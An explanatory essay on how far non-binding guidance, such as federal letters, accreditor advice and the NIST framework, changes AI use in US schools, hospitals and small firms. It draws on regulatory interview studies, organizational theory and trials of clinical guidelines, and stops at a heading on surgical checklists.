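# How Much Non-Binding Guidance Changes the Use of AI in Schools, Hospitals and Small Firms

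## What is non-binding guidance, and why do AI rules for schools, hospitals and small firms so often take this form?

Non-binding guidance is published advice that nobody has a legal duty to follow. In it, an authority such as a government department or professional body recommends a way of doing something or explains how it interprets an existing law. Much of what American schools, hospitals and small firms hear from authorities about artificial intelligence (AI) takes this form. These organizations are mostly deployers, which means they use AI systems that other companies, the developers, build. It is hard to tell from outside how much the guidance changes. A school district can know about a piece of guidance, and even write a policy to match it, without changing what happens in its classrooms.

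### Guidance, legislative rules and soft law

US law usually contrasts guidance with legislative rules, which are agency regulations that have the force of law. Before issuing a legislative rule, an agency must normally publish a proposal and take comments from the people the rule would bind, a process called notice and comment. Guidance is exempt from this process. The Yale law professor Nicholas Parrillo, in *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), explains that the exemption lets an agency speak quickly, and that in return the agency should treat its guidance as its current thinking and give a fair hearing to anyone who wants to do something else. Agencies publish guidance in many forms, including circulars, bulletins and FAQs, and nobody has a full count. Parrillo cites estimates that an agency's guidance runs to twenty, forty or even two hundred times as many pages as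 its regulations.

Schools received a typical example of non-binding guidance in July 2025, when the U.S. Department of Education sent a "Dear Colleague" letter on AI to organizations that receive its grants or might apply for them. The department told them that they may spend federal grant money on AI, such as for curriculum tools and tutoring. It also said that AI projects should be educator-led, ethical, accessible to people with disabilities, open about new tools and compliant with federal privacy law, according to a summary in the trade publication K-12 Dive. Guidance commonly mixes legal requirements with advice in this way. Privacy law binds schools with or without the letter, whereas "educator-led" is only a recommendation. The department issued the letter without a public comment period. At about the same time, it proposed making AI a priority in awarding grants, and it opened that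 proposal to 30 days of public comment, according to *Department of Education Issues Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, a bulletin from NAICU, an association of private colleges.

The hospital example comes from outside government. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI released joint guidance for health systems (Coalition for Health AI, 2025). *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* has seven elements, including a governance structure, regular monitoring of AI tools, confidential reporting of AI-related safety events, and staff training. The National Law Review described it as voluntary for now but likely to inform later accreditation. The trade magazine 24x7 reported that the Joint Commission has since added a certification program, which is also voluntary.

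Certification programs and guidance are different, but both are forms of soft law. Marchant's *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* uses that term for instruments that set substantive expectations government cannot directly enforce. These include private standards, codes of conduct, professional guidelines and certification programs, whoever issues them.

Small firms have no accreditor or common funder to issue them guidance. The closest equivalent is general-purpose advice such as the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for organizations of every size and sector. A five-person accounting practice has to work out for itself which parts apply.

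### Many units and weak lines of command

All three sectors are decentralized, made up of many separate units with their own budgets and managers. Any authority above these units can give them few direct orders, and in many of them professionals rely on their own judgment for much of the day.

The National Center for Education Statistics' *Operational and student membership status of public elementary and secondary schools* lists 13,303 regular school districts operating in 2023–24, plus 4,212 independent charter agencies, which run only charter schools. Together with some smaller categories of agency, they oversee about 99,000 public schools; K-12 Dive gives 99,073 for 2024–25. Locally elected boards govern most districts, according to Ballotpedia's *Public school district (United States)*.

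Hospitals are fewer and more often grouped into systems. The American Hospital Association's *Fast Facts on U.S. Hospitals, 2026* (2026) counts 6,100, of which 5,121 are community hospitals. About 70% of the community hospitals belong to a larger system and 1,554 stand alone, so decisions about AI are probably made in far fewer places than there are hospitals.

There are 36.2 million small firms under the common research definition, an independent business with fewer than 500 employees. That total is slightly misleading here, because the SBA Office of Advocacy's *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026) reports that 29.8 million of them have no employees, which leaves about 6.4 million employers.

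Units like these can and do make their own choices. In September 2026, little more than a year after the federal letter encouraging AI in schools, New York City's mayor and schools chancellor announced a moratorium on student-facing generative AI. It covers nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the system's enrollment. *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (Klein, 2026) describes it as part of a growing national movement to limit AI in schools. The department had told districts what they may do with grant money but had not ordered them to do anything, so the city was not defying it. Across the rest of New York State, according to the opinion piece *New York Schools Need Statewide AI Guidelines* (GovTech, 2026), districts are making hundreds of separate decisions that could become hundreds of different established practices.

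Control is also loose inside each organization. In 1976 the organizational theorist Karl Weick described schools as loosely coupled systems, meaning that their parts respond to one another weakly and only occasionally. Labaree (2023), in *Educational Organizations as Loosely-Coupled Systems*, applies the idea to six nested levels of American schooling, from the federal government down through state, district, school and classroom to the student, each partly buffered from the one above. In Weick's account, schools tightly control who teaches and whom they teach but exert little control over the teaching itself, which supervisors seldom inspect. This pattern readily extends to AI, since district officials know whether a teacher is certified but have little idea what that teacher types into a chatbot after hours.

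*Loosely Coupled Organizations Revisited* questions the standard picture of schools as loosely coupled and points to ways they do constrain teachers' work. Looking back on his original paper, Weick (1988), in *Loose Coupling*, endorsed the view that organizations are loose and tight at the same time, on different dimensions, and noted that researchers had stopped equating looseness with ineffectiveness. That view seems right for AI. A district can block a chatbot on its own network in an afternoon, but it is harder to get several hundred teachers to check a chatbot's output before they rely on it, and a good deal of AI guidance depends on that kind of change.

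### Why authorities choose guidance

Speed is the most obvious reason AI rules often take the form of non-binding guidance. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University argue in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* that regulation is too slow and procedural to keep up with AI, while any organization can create a soft-law program and revise it when conditions change.

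Often the authority also lacks the power to do more. The Department of Education runs no school districts, and federal law forbids it to control their curriculum. It does control grant money, which helps explain why its AI letter is about grants. The Joint Commission cannot make law. It can refuse to accredit a hospital, which is a serious threat, but it did not make accreditation depend on following its AI guidance. Preference also played a part. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI argue that voluntary reporting of safety events is less likely to create a regulatory burden that stifles innovation.

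Another reason for choosing guidance is that AI tools change, and a regulation that named particular tests might go out of date before it took effect. Vendors update their tools, and the data fed into them drift over time, so software that performed well in the spring may perform differently by the autumn. The two organizations therefore ask hospitals to keep evaluating tools on their own data and patients, after deployment as well as before. They also call their document initial and high-level, with more detailed "playbooks" to follow.

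The same guidance also has to serve very different institutions, from a large university medical center to a critical access hospital (the official term for a small, usually remote hospital). The Joint Commission surveyed both kinds, among others, before writing its guidance, which leaves a lot to local judgment. Under the guidance, hospitals should consider how close a tool is to decisions about patients and what could go wrong if it performs poorly. They should check tools that drive clinical decisions more often than tools that help with paperwork, and where possible use their existing quality and safety committees.

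These reasons are all respectable, but authorities may also choose guidance because it takes little money or effort to issue. An authority that publishes a recommendation needs no inspectors and can point to the document when someone asks what it is doing about AI.

### What critics dislike about it

Critics object to guidance on two grounds that do not fit together very well. One group thinks it binds too much. They say officials apply guidance as rigidly as regulation, which lets agencies in effect make rules without hearing from anyone the rules will affect. Parrillo interviewed 135 people in government, industry and advocacy groups and concluded that this complaint has a real basis in some fields of regulation and much less in others.

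The other complaint is that guidance binds too little. Marchant, who favors soft law for AI at least in the short term, calls such measures inherently imperfect because government cannot directly enforce them. The best-known evidence on this point comes from his survey with Gutierrez. They collected 634 AI soft-law programs published worldwide between 2001 and 2019 and coded each for up to 107 variables and themes. About 90% of the programs dated from the last three years of that period. Public bodies created 36% of them, alliances of government, companies and non-profits another 21%, and alliances of non-profits and companies 12%.

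Only about 30% of the programs publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, an account of the same project, puts the share with no public mechanism for making sure the program would deliver at about two-thirds. "Mechanism" is defined broadly enough to include an internal committee or a set of indicators. The figures also describe only what the documents contain, which is a poor guide to what happened afterwards, since a named committee may never meet and a funder may check on a program that has nothing in writing. The collection stops in 2019, so it predates all the AI guidance described above. Still, the figures suggest that the people who write soft law for AI have often given little thought, at least in public, to how anyone would come to follow it.

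Guidance is also easy to withdraw. On December 3, 2026, the Department of Education rescinded 118 guidance documents that it called "outdated, inconsistent or unnecessary" (Knott, 2026, *ED Rescinds ‘Outdated’ Guidance Docs*). One was a Biden-era document on biased uses of AI (Klein, 2026, *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools*). The department presents the move as a curb on federal overreach, while one expert expects it to confuse schools (cited in Modan, 2026, *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents*). A district that based its own policy on the old document must now decide whether to keep that policy.

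### Four levels of uptake

People who ask whether guidance "works" may have any of four things in mind.

1. Awareness: someone in the organization knows that the guidance exists.
2. A written policy: the organization has adopted a document, or set up a committee, in line with it.
3. Changed practice: people do their daily work differently.
4. Changed outcomes: students, patients or customers are better off.

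In a hypothetical but ordinary school district, an assistant superintendent reads guidance in August from the state education department recommending, among other things, that teachers keep students' names out of public chatbots. By October the school board has adopted a two-page AI policy that includes this recommendation, and the district has posted it on its website among the board papers. Nobody emails the policy to teachers or mentions it at a training day. In November an English teacher pastes thirty essays into a chatbot, including the students' names, and asks for comments on each.

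This district's central office knows about the guidance, and the district has a written policy, but practice has not changed and students' data are no safer than they were in July. A researcher who surveyed superintendents would accurately report a success, even though an equally accurate survey of teachers would show that they had never heard of the policy.

Real districts may well resemble this one. GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026) cites a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, which found that 85% of teachers used AI in the 2024–25 school year but only about half had received any training or information about it from someone at their school. Those figures don't show how many of the teachers who received neither worked in a district with a policy.

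The levels also need not come in order. A teacher might find the state's guidance on their own and stop pasting in students' names, even if the district has no policy. A change in practice can also fail to improve the outcome if, for example, the teacher removes the names but the essays still identify the students because they describe their families.

### Paper compliance

The district in this example shows paper compliance, since it adopted the policy that the guidance recommended but daily work stayed the same. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gives the classic explanation. It distinguishes an organization's formal structure (its offices, policies and programs) from what its members do all day. It argues that organizations adopt many of these structures because the surrounding society regards them as proper and modern. Having them makes an organization more legitimate,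 which brings it money and a better chance of survival, whether or not the structures help with the work.

An organization's formal structure can conflict with its work because general rules fit particular cases badly. Applying the rules strictly would disrupt the work, while openly rejecting them would damage the organization's reputation. Organizations avoid this choice through what Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. They keep the structure, let the work depart from it, and avoid looking closely at the gap. They leave decisions to professionals, keep their goals vague and make inspection ceremonial. Schools and hospitals were among Meyer and Rowan's main examples: "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients. Schools produce students, not learning."

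People can do all this in good faith. Meyer and Rowan insist that the confidence people place in such structures is in no way fraudulent, and that committed staff often make things work informally. The assistant superintendent in the invented district probably believes that the policy is protecting students. Outsiders help sustain that belief because they too tend to avoid checking.

Their paper is a theoretical argument with illustrations, and it does not measure how common decoupling is. It predicts that organizations in the same field will look alike on paper but differ a good deal in practice. If so, a rapid spread of AI policies is weak evidence that anyone is working differently. The easiest parts of any guidance should also spread first. A hospital can set up an AI governance committee with a memo and a recurring meeting, whereas testing a model every few months on its own patients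 takes analysts and data.

Small firms fit the theory less well. Meyer and Rowan placed organizations along a range, from those whose output is hard to judge to those whose customers can inspect what they get. Many small firms are closer to the second end and have less to gain from displaying a policy. In a firm of four, the owner who would read the guidance is often also the person using the tool, so paper compliance should be rarer. The more common failure is probably that nobody in the firm has heard of the guidance.

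## Why would an organization follow guidance that does not bind it?

An organization may follow guidance because ignoring it, though lawful, would hurt the organization, or because following it is useful. The harm depends mostly on what else the organization needs from the authority that issued the guidance. A hospital that bills Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for people over 65, has a lot to lose by antagonizing the officials who pay it, while a small building contractor may never meet a federal safety inspector. Parrillo's 2019 interview study gives the fullest account of these pressures. It predates AI guidance but covers hospitals, banks, drug companies and small employers.

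### Parrillo's interviews

Between September 2016 and July 2017, Parrillo interviewed 135 people who dealt with guidance in their work, usually for 60 to 90 minutes and without a fixed list of questions. Of these, 26% were career agency officials, 48% worked in industry, and 19% worked in unions and other non-governmental organizations. He found them by chain referral, starting with contacts of the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure and had commissioned the research. He asked these contacts who knew about guidance from experience, interviewed the people they named, and asked those people for more names. In *Written Testimony of Nicholas R. Parrillo* (2018), he defended this method as suited to a subject so little explored that a researcher cannot know in advance what to ask.

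The interviews covered eight regulatory fields, though nearly half of the interviewees specialized in either the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Reviewing the study for Jotwell, Edward Rubin concedes that interviews like these cannot show how frequent a practice is, but finds it convincing when several people with decades of experience call a practice widespread. That seems fair for large, heavily regulated companies, but less so for small ones. Well-connected insiders recommended the interviewees as experts on guidance, and such experts have probably not spent their careers in firms that don't read it.

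The study also did not measure compliance. Interviewees talked about companies "following" guidance, which could mean that a company rewrote its policy, changed its daily work, or both. All the agencies were federal and none dealt with education, so applying the findings to a state education department or a private accreditor such as the Joint Commission requires some extrapolation.

Subject to those limits, Parrillo's main finding is that regulated organizations often feel overwhelming pressure to follow guidance, but only under certain conditions. The officials who write the guidance control almost none of those conditions. Two documents with identical wording could have very different effects in two sectors, and Parrillo traces the difference to four sources of pressure.

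### Needing approval in advance

The pressure to follow guidance is strongest when an organization needs an agency's approval before it can go ahead. Its strength depends on how badly the organization needs the approval, how uncertain the decision is, how much it would cost to reapply after a refusal, and how long the agency can take. If the law is vague and the agency sometimes refuses, applicants look for any clue to what it will accept, and guidance is the obvious one. A former senior FDA official told Parrillo that the two rules for getting a drug approved are to find out what the FDA wants and then "do it and don't argue."

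Medicare payment works similarly. A former division director at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs the program, said that lawyers typically advised against any investment that departed from Medicare guidance, even if the guidance made no sense. The first reason she gave was that healthcare providers do not want to buy equipment, bill for its use and then find that Medicare won't pay, though the penalties for Medicare fraud are frightening too.

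Pesticide regulation offers something close to a controlled comparison, because the same company deals with the same agency before and after it gets the approval it needs. A manufacturer must register a new pesticide with the EPA before selling it, and manufacturers run the safety studies the way the agency's guidance describes. Once a pesticide is registered, the registration normally stays in place, and the EPA must go through a lengthy proceeding to cancel it. An EPA official said that a manufacturer can then answer the agency's further requests with "thanks, we're not interested."

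Organic certification is the closest example to hospital accreditation. The Department of Agriculture accredits the organizations that certify organic farms for five years at a time. It cannot warn a certifier merely for departing from guidance, but it can issue a warning under a regulation that it interprets the same way as the guidance. The pressure is milder than at the FDA because a certifier keeps its accreditation while its renewal is pending and gets time to correct problems. Even so, the program's top official said certifiers were following some guidance "reluctantly" while complaining about it.

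### Staying on good terms

Some organizations follow guidance to build goodwill with an agency they deal with year after year. The rules are too complicated for anyone to obey completely, so these organizations expect an inspector to find something wrong eventually, and they want the inspector to treat it as an honest mistake.

Banks are the clearest case. Each of a bank's regulators usually examines it every one to three years, and many banks have several regulators. A former senior Federal Reserve official who has advised banks told Parrillo that a bank should never tell an examiner that something was only guidance. By following guidance, the bank hopes the examiner will "cut [it] a break" over some unrelated mistake. Still, another interviewee thought that a line of business worth $100 million might justify antagonizing a regulator, though one worth $10 million or $20 million would not.

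Differences between banks and nonbanks suggest that an organization's relationship with its regulator affects whether it follows guidance. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau oversees large banks and thousands of nonbanks, such as payday lenders and debt collectors. A former senior official there said that banks generally read guidance and usually act on it, whereas nonbanks often "hope the agency will never find them." Banks also need approval for mergers and new branches and are more likely to employ compliance staff, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the relationship.

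Companies may benefit from a regulator's goodwill. Parrillo cites a statistical study covering 1993 to 2003, which found that companies that reported their own air-pollution violations under a voluntary EPA policy had fewer inspections afterwards than comparable companies. But several people who knew the FDA well thought companies' fears of retaliation were overblown, and one said that the staff who review new drugs would not know about a company's other disputes. Even so, a company that believes an agency will retaliate will act much as it would if the threat were real.

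Guidance that does not bind an organization may also bind the inspector who visits it. *Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms* (2022), a study of three federal agencies, found that officials at each believed guidance had to be able to bind their own frontline staff, since otherwise two inspectors might treat the same situation differently. An inspector may therefore have no authority to accept an organization's reasons for departing from the guidance.

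### Compliance staff inside the organization

The employees who decide whether to follow guidance often have little interest in whether it is legally binding. Since 1991 federal sentencing guidelines have encouraged companies to build compliance programs, and large firms in healthcare and finance have hired many compliance officers. Many of these officers are not lawyers. They want to know what the agency expects, and they add it to the company's list of things to do. The general counsel of a Fortune 500 company told Parrillo that she could not remember the operations staff who handle guidance ever asking whether the company could ignore some of it.

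Compliance staff probably affect written policy most directly. The former Federal Reserve official described compliance officers incorporating guidance into a bank's internal policies and procedures to avoid scrutiny from examiners. These interviews cannot show whether the bank's lending staff then worked differently.

Small organizations can sometimes hire another company to keep track of guidance for them. Physician practices seldom have compliance staff, but many pay a specialized company to handle their billing. The billing company learns and follows Medicare's highly technical guidance, which the former Medicare official said had raised compliance among the practices. Doctors could therefore follow guidance closely without knowing it exists. AI vendors might do the same for their customers by building the recommendations into their products.

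### The expected cost of enforcement

Finally, an agency may take action against an organization after the fact. It cannot punish anyone for departing from guidance as such, but it can accuse the organization of breaking the law that the guidance interprets. Parrillo breaks the resulting cost into four parts, which fit into a simple formula:

Expected cost per year = *p* × (*c* + *q* × *s*)

Here *p* is the chance in any year that the agency notices the departure and opens a case. The case costs the organization *c*, including legal bills, staff time and bad publicity, whoever wins. The agency finds a violation with probability *q*, and the sanction then costs *s*. The organization can compare the total with what it saves by ignoring the guidance. An executive at a drug manufacturer said her company does a calculation much like this, multiplying the probability of enforcement by the damage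 to the business.

Bad publicity can cost some companies more than penalties do. According to the share-price studies that Parrillo reviews, companies caught harming their own customers or investors often lose far more than they pay in penalties and settlements, about seven times as much in accounting fraud cases. Companies caught polluting lose only about as much as they pay. He found no comparable evidence for small firms, which are less likely to have a brand to protect.

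Only four of the 135 interviewees gave judicial deference as a reason to follow guidance, and only one of them discussed it more than briefly. Lawyers might expect it to matter more, because judges sometimes defer to an agency's reading of the law, which would make *q* larger for anyone who departs from that reading. Parrillo suspects that a judge's opinion is too remote. Before it matters, the agency has to notice the organization, and the organization has to fight the case to the end and then sue.

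### Workplace safety, where all four pressures are weak

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) publishes a lot of guidance for employers. A safety consultant who had worked there for 29 years told Parrillo that the average construction company or manufacturer followed it "not at all", because they found it hard enough to comply with the binding rules. Others were less sure, and a former OSHA analyst said that nobody systematically checks whether employers follow the guidance. The evidence for this well-known example of weak guidance is therefore practitioners' impressions.

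OSHA's case fits the theory, because employers do not need the agency's approval before they open a workplace, and few have any relationship with it. Interviewees who gave a figure estimated that OSHA had enough inspectors to visit each employer once every 70 to 140 years. By contrast, a separate agency inspected each mine four times a year, and a safety advocate who had worked at both agencies said that mine operators got to know their inspectors and received guidance "all the time."

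Smaller firms also usually have nobody on staff to promote the guidance. A former deputy head of OSHA said that a full-time safety employee would be rare in a company with fewer than 500 to 1,000 employees. However, a workplace safety lawyer had represented contractors with 50 to 300 employees, and most of them had at least one. Fines are also low. Staff at the advocacy group Public Citizen said they are often $3,000 to $5,000 and occasionally around $200,000.

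If an inspector comes once every 140 years and fines an employer $5,000 each time, the fines cost about $36 a year on average. If the inspector comes every 70 years, they cost about $71. An owner whose time is worth $40 an hour would lose more than $36 by spending an hour reading the guidance.

The incentive now looks even weaker. EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High* reports figures from the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, showing that federal OSHA has enough inspectors to visit each workplace once every 191 years, compared with once every 84 years in 1991. The average federal penalty for a serious violation was $4,678 in fiscal year 2025. Dividing that penalty by 191 years gives an expected cost of about $24 a year.

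This crude arithmetic leaves out legal bills and the cost of fixing whatever the inspector finds, which can be much larger than the fine. Big employers and those in industries that OSHA targets also face more inspections than average. On the other hand, the arithmetic assumes that every inspection ends in a fine, but an employer who departs from guidance may not have broken any law.

Employers also have reasons to protect their workers that have nothing to do with OSHA. David Sarvadi, a lawyer who spent more than fifteen years as an industrial hygienist, told Parrillo that compliance depends on the subject. "If somebody will die, people care about that," he said, while paperwork gets less attention. AI guidance includes both matters of life and death, such as checking whether a tool misses signs of sepsis, and tasks that many people will see as paperwork, such as keeping an inventory of approved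 chatbots.

Opposition from business groups is poor evidence that guidance is changing what their members do. Business groups have fought OSHA guidance fiercely in court and in Congress, but trade associations and outside lawyers took most of the initiative. A leading lawyer on the employers' side said that getting companies to support these fights was often "like pulling teeth."

*Motivating Management* (Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan, 2005) presents a more serious challenge. It reports interviews with managers in the electroplating and chemical industries about environmental rules. Deterrence of any kind worried small and medium-sized firms far more than large ones, and the strongest influence on managers was the overall effect of sustained inspection and enforcement rather than any particular penalty. This is compatible with the earlier finding if small firms ignore agencies they never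 see but take a visible one very seriously, since a fine or a lawyer's bill takes a larger share of a small budget. Being small does not in itself make a firm indifferent to guidance.

### A hospital and Medicare

At the other extreme, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services can exclude a healthcare provider from Medicare and other federal health programs. The office excludes about 3,000 to 4,000 people and firms a year. It has rarely excluded hospitals, but Sacred Heart Hospital in Chicago, which had 119 beds, closed quickly after its exclusion in 2013. The law allows exclusion for any false claim for payment, however small. Parrillo concludes that this gives the office great bargaining power, even though it uses the sanction far more narrowly than the law allows.

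A remote threat of exclusion can outweigh a fairly likely fine, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that exclusion would close a hospital, costing it and its owners $200 million, and that ignoring a piece of billing guidance creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of exclusion each year. The expected cost is $20,000 a year, about 560 times the small employer's $36, although exclusion is about 70 times less likely than the safety inspection. This comparison probably understates the pressure on the hospital. An employer can pay a $5,000 fine and carry on, but a hospital that closes has no later years in which to recover the loss, so it will usually settle before exclusion is decided.

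This threat backs guidance on billing, but not all the guidance a hospital reads. It could matter for an AI tool that suggests billing codes, because a bad suggestion can lead to a false claim. It matters much less for advice to retest a model that analyzes X-rays.

### Following guidance without a threat

Organizations often want guidance. Parrillo guesses that most firms in most industries want it most of the time, because it saves them from working out alone what an agency thinks. The lawyer for the home appliance manufacturers' association said that without it they would be "cast adrift." A former official of the Securities and Exchange Commission recalled spending 30 hours a week answering companies' questions by telephone, before the agency moved toward publishing general guidance. A state's model policy saves a school district with no AI specialist weeks of drafting, though training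 several hundred teachers still takes as long as before.

Guidance can also be reassuring. The nearest evidence comes from *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan, 2005), a survey of officials at 233 firms about penalties for breaking environmental law. When given a description of a heavy penalty against another company in their industry, 42% of respondents recognized the case, while 89% could identify some enforcement action against another firm. Of the firms surveyed, 63% said they had taken some compliance-related action after hearing about such cases.

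Most of the firms were already complying for other reasons. The researchers concluded that the news mainly reminded them to check their routines and reassured them that compliance was not foolish, since competitors who broke the rules were getting caught. AI guidance can also remind people of things they meant to do, but it offers less of this reassurance, because a hospital that pays to test its models can't be sure that anyone will catch a hospital that doesn't. It may still take some comfort in being able to tell its board that it followed the recommended approach.

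Professional identity is another motive. Thornton and colleagues point to earlier research on chief nurses in Australian nursing homes, who felt a strong duty to comply with regulatory norms, and on home builders, who ranked a duty to comply with building requirements well above fear of fines. These findings concern binding rules, but teachers and clinicians may feel a similar duty to follow advice from their own professions, particularly if it resembles what they already regard as good work. A nurse who readily checks a doubtful dosage suggested by an AI tool may see no professional duty to fill out a form about the tool's training data.

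Organizations copy one another too. A former EPA official told Parrillo that companies "passed around" letters his office had written to answer a single company's question, and that others began to rely on them. Meyer and Rowan's theory of formal structures suggests that organizations will copy one another a good deal when nobody is sure what responsible use of AI looks like. A school district can download its neighbor's AI policy but cannot easily see what the neighbor's teachers do with it.

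### Four predictions for AI guidance

The table scores four kinds of organization on Parrillo's four sources of pressure, only as they apply to AI guidance. The scores are judgments, and another reader might set several of them one step higher or lower.

| Organization | Approval in advance | Continuing relationship | Compliance staff | Expected cost of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School district | Weak | Moderate | Weak to moderate | Weak |
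| Large hospital system | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
| Rural hospital | Moderate | Moderate | Weak | Weak to moderate |
| 15-person firm | None | None | None | Very weak |

A school district usually doesn't need permission to let teachers use a chatbot, but a district applying for a federal grant has reason to echo the U.S. Department of Education's language on AI. Districts also deal constantly with their state education department, mostly about other things. A district's technology director may be the closest thing it has to an AI compliance officer. Most districts will probably know about the guidance, and many will adopt a policy, especially where the state asks to see one. Teaching will probably change much less and vary from one classroom to the next.

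The large hospital system depends on Medicare payments and usually on accreditation. Neither is conditional on following the Joint Commission's AI guidance, but hospital managers may reasonably expect an accreditor's advice to become a requirement. The system also employs people whose job is to watch for such changes. It is therefore likely to have an AI policy and a committee fairly soon, and it has the analysts to do some local evaluation, which means testing a model on its own patients. That testing will probably be patchy, because outsiders can check whether a committee exists far more easily than they can judge the quality of a test.

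A rural hospital needs Medicare's money as badly as a large system does, but it is short of staff, and the person who reads the AI guidance may also handle privacy, billing and infection control. Rural hospitals should therefore be somewhat less likely than large systems to know about the guidance, and less likely to have a policy. The gap should be widest in local evaluation, because even a hospital eager to satisfy its accreditor needs data and someone to analyze them. If rural hospitals test their models about as often as large systems do, either compliance staff matter less than assumed here or vendors are doing the testing for them.

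The 15-person firm has almost no one to fear if it ignores AI guidance, and most firms like it probably don't know the guidance exists. How they use AI will depend on the owner's common sense and the software's default settings. The most likely exceptions are firms with a large customer that asks about AI, or with an outside provider that follows the guidance for them, as the billing companies do for doctors. If many small firms with neither still follow the guidance, usefulness and professional pride must matter more than the interviews suggest.

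## What happened when earlier guidance was tested in hospitals, schools and firms?

Researchers tested whether guidance works long before there was any guidance on AI, and the best studies compared what people said they did with records of what they did. The results suggest that published advice reaches people easily but changes their daily work only a little unless someone does more than publish it, such as having a respected colleague teach it. Most of the strong evidence comes from hospitals, which keep detailed records. The evidence on schools and firms is thinner, and very little of it concerns small firms.

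### Ontario's cesarean guideline

In the 1980s a nationally endorsed Canadian statement recommended that doctors perform fewer cesarean sections. Lomas and colleagues surveyed obstetricians and hospitals in Ontario before and after its release. They compared the answers with hospital discharge data, which show how women actually gave birth.

Between 87% and 94% of the obstetricians knew about the guideline, and more than 80% agreed with it, but they answered only 67% of the questions on its content correctly. A third of the obstetricians and hospitals said they had changed their practice because of it. Obstetricians reported performing repeat cesareans on 61.1% of women who had already had one, down from 72.2%.

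According to the discharge data, cesarean rates were 15% to 49% higher than the obstetricians had reported, and the earlier upward trend had barely changed. A National Academies report describes the guidance's effect on actual practice as minimal but statistically significant.

The obstetricians' attitudes already matched the recommendations before the guideline came out, so they didn't need persuading. Lomas and colleagues concluded that a guideline may make doctors consider changing, but that rapid change is unlikely unless other incentives are added or disincentives are removed. Their study covers one operation in one province and has no comparison group, and it can't rule out a slower effect.

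### Why surveys and before-and-after comparisons mislead

The obstetricians in the Ontario survey overstated how often they followed the guidance, though not necessarily deliberately. Few people count how often they follow a piece of advice, and they probably remember the times they did better than the times they didn't. Researchers can avoid this problem by using records kept for another purpose, such as billing or discharge data.

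Records don't solve the problem of existing trends. Soumerai, McLaughlin and Gurwitz (1998) studied a program to improve the treatment of heart attacks. One of its aims was to reduce the routine use of lidocaine, a drug that doctors had long given to prevent irregular heartbeats. Lidocaine use fell by about 50% in the group that received the program. It also fell by about 50% in the group that did not, because medical opinion was already turning against the practice. Without the comparison group, the program would have looked like a great success. The correction is a subtraction:

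Estimated effect = change in the group that received the guidance − change in the comparison group

For lidocaine, the result is about zero. Researchers call this method difference-in-differences when they apply the formula to groups they did not assign at random. It then gives the right answer only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

That condition often fails because organizations that choose to follow guidance differ from those that don't. The resulting bias can run in either direction. An enthusiastic hospital might have improved anyway, whereas a company with a poor record might sign a code of conduct to improve its image. Random assignment addresses both problems by making the groups alike, on average, in everything except the guidance. Researchers often assign whole hospitals instead of individual doctors because doctors in the same building talk to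 each other.

When economists can't assign organizations to a program at random, they sometimes look for an instrumental variable, something that affects whether an organization joins the program but has no other connection with the result they are measuring. It is hard to verify that no other connection exists, so these estimates deserve less trust than those from a good trial.

Medical researchers have long applied such standards. *No magic bullets*, a review of 102 trials of ways to improve clinicians' performance, included only studies that measured performance or health objectively and assigned people at random or nearly at random. Research on schools and firms rarely meets these standards.

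### Respected colleagues and feedback

After the disappointing result in Ontario, the same research group ran a randomized trial, published in 1991, with 76 physicians in 16 community hospitals. The guideline recommended that more women attempt labor after a previous cesarean. Some physicians received audit and feedback, in which someone measures a professional's work against a standard and reports the result back. Others learned about the guideline from an opinion leader, a doctor whom local colleagues had named as influential. A control group received neither.

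The researchers checked the charts of all 3,552 cases. After 24 months, audit and feedback had made no difference. In the group whose physicians were taught by an opinion leader, the rate of attempted labor was 46% higher than in the control group and the rate of vaginal birth was 85% higher. The overall cesarean rate fell only in this group. Its patients spent less time in the hospital, and the researchers found no clinical harm from the change.

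This is among the best evidence on guidance, since it shows a change in practice and at least one better outcome. But 16 hospitals split three ways is a small sample, and the result may have depended heavily on the personalities of a few doctors. *Local opinion leaders* (Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) describes such people as credible and trustworthy colleagues who spread good evidence, for instance through informal one-to-one teaching. Results elsewhere have been weaker. In one review, six of the seven trials that measured practice found some improvement, but in only two was it both statistically significant and clinically important.

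The heart attack program also combined opinion leaders with feedback. Soumerai and colleagues concluded that this combination can speed up the use of aspirin and beta-blockers, which are fairly safe. It did not increase the riskier use of clot-dissolving drugs in elderly patients. Nearly two-thirds of the eligible patients who did not get those drugs were over 85, had other severe illnesses or had arrived at least six hours late. Their doctors may have had good reasons not to follow the advice, so perfect compliance would be the wrong target.

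Far more trials have tested audit and feedback. The latest review, *Audit and feedback*, comes from Cochrane, which compiles systematic reviews of healthcare research. It covers 292 randomized studies up to June 2020, of which 177 had yes-or-no measures of practice that could be pooled. The median improvement in recommended practice was 2.7 percentage points. A quarter of the results showed no improvement or a decline, and another quarter showed a gain of 8.6 points or more. In a separate analysis that gave larger studies more weight, the average gain was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2).

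For every 100 patients who should receive a treatment, feedback typically leads to about three to six more of them getting it. That gain is worthwhile if the feedback is cheap, but it is probably much smaller than many people who set up such programs hope for. The reviewers rated 39% of the studies at high risk of bias, and many studies combined feedback with training or reminders. Clinicians in the control groups could presumably read the same guidelines, so these figures measure what feedback adds to published advice, not the effect of the advice alone.

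### Surgical checklists

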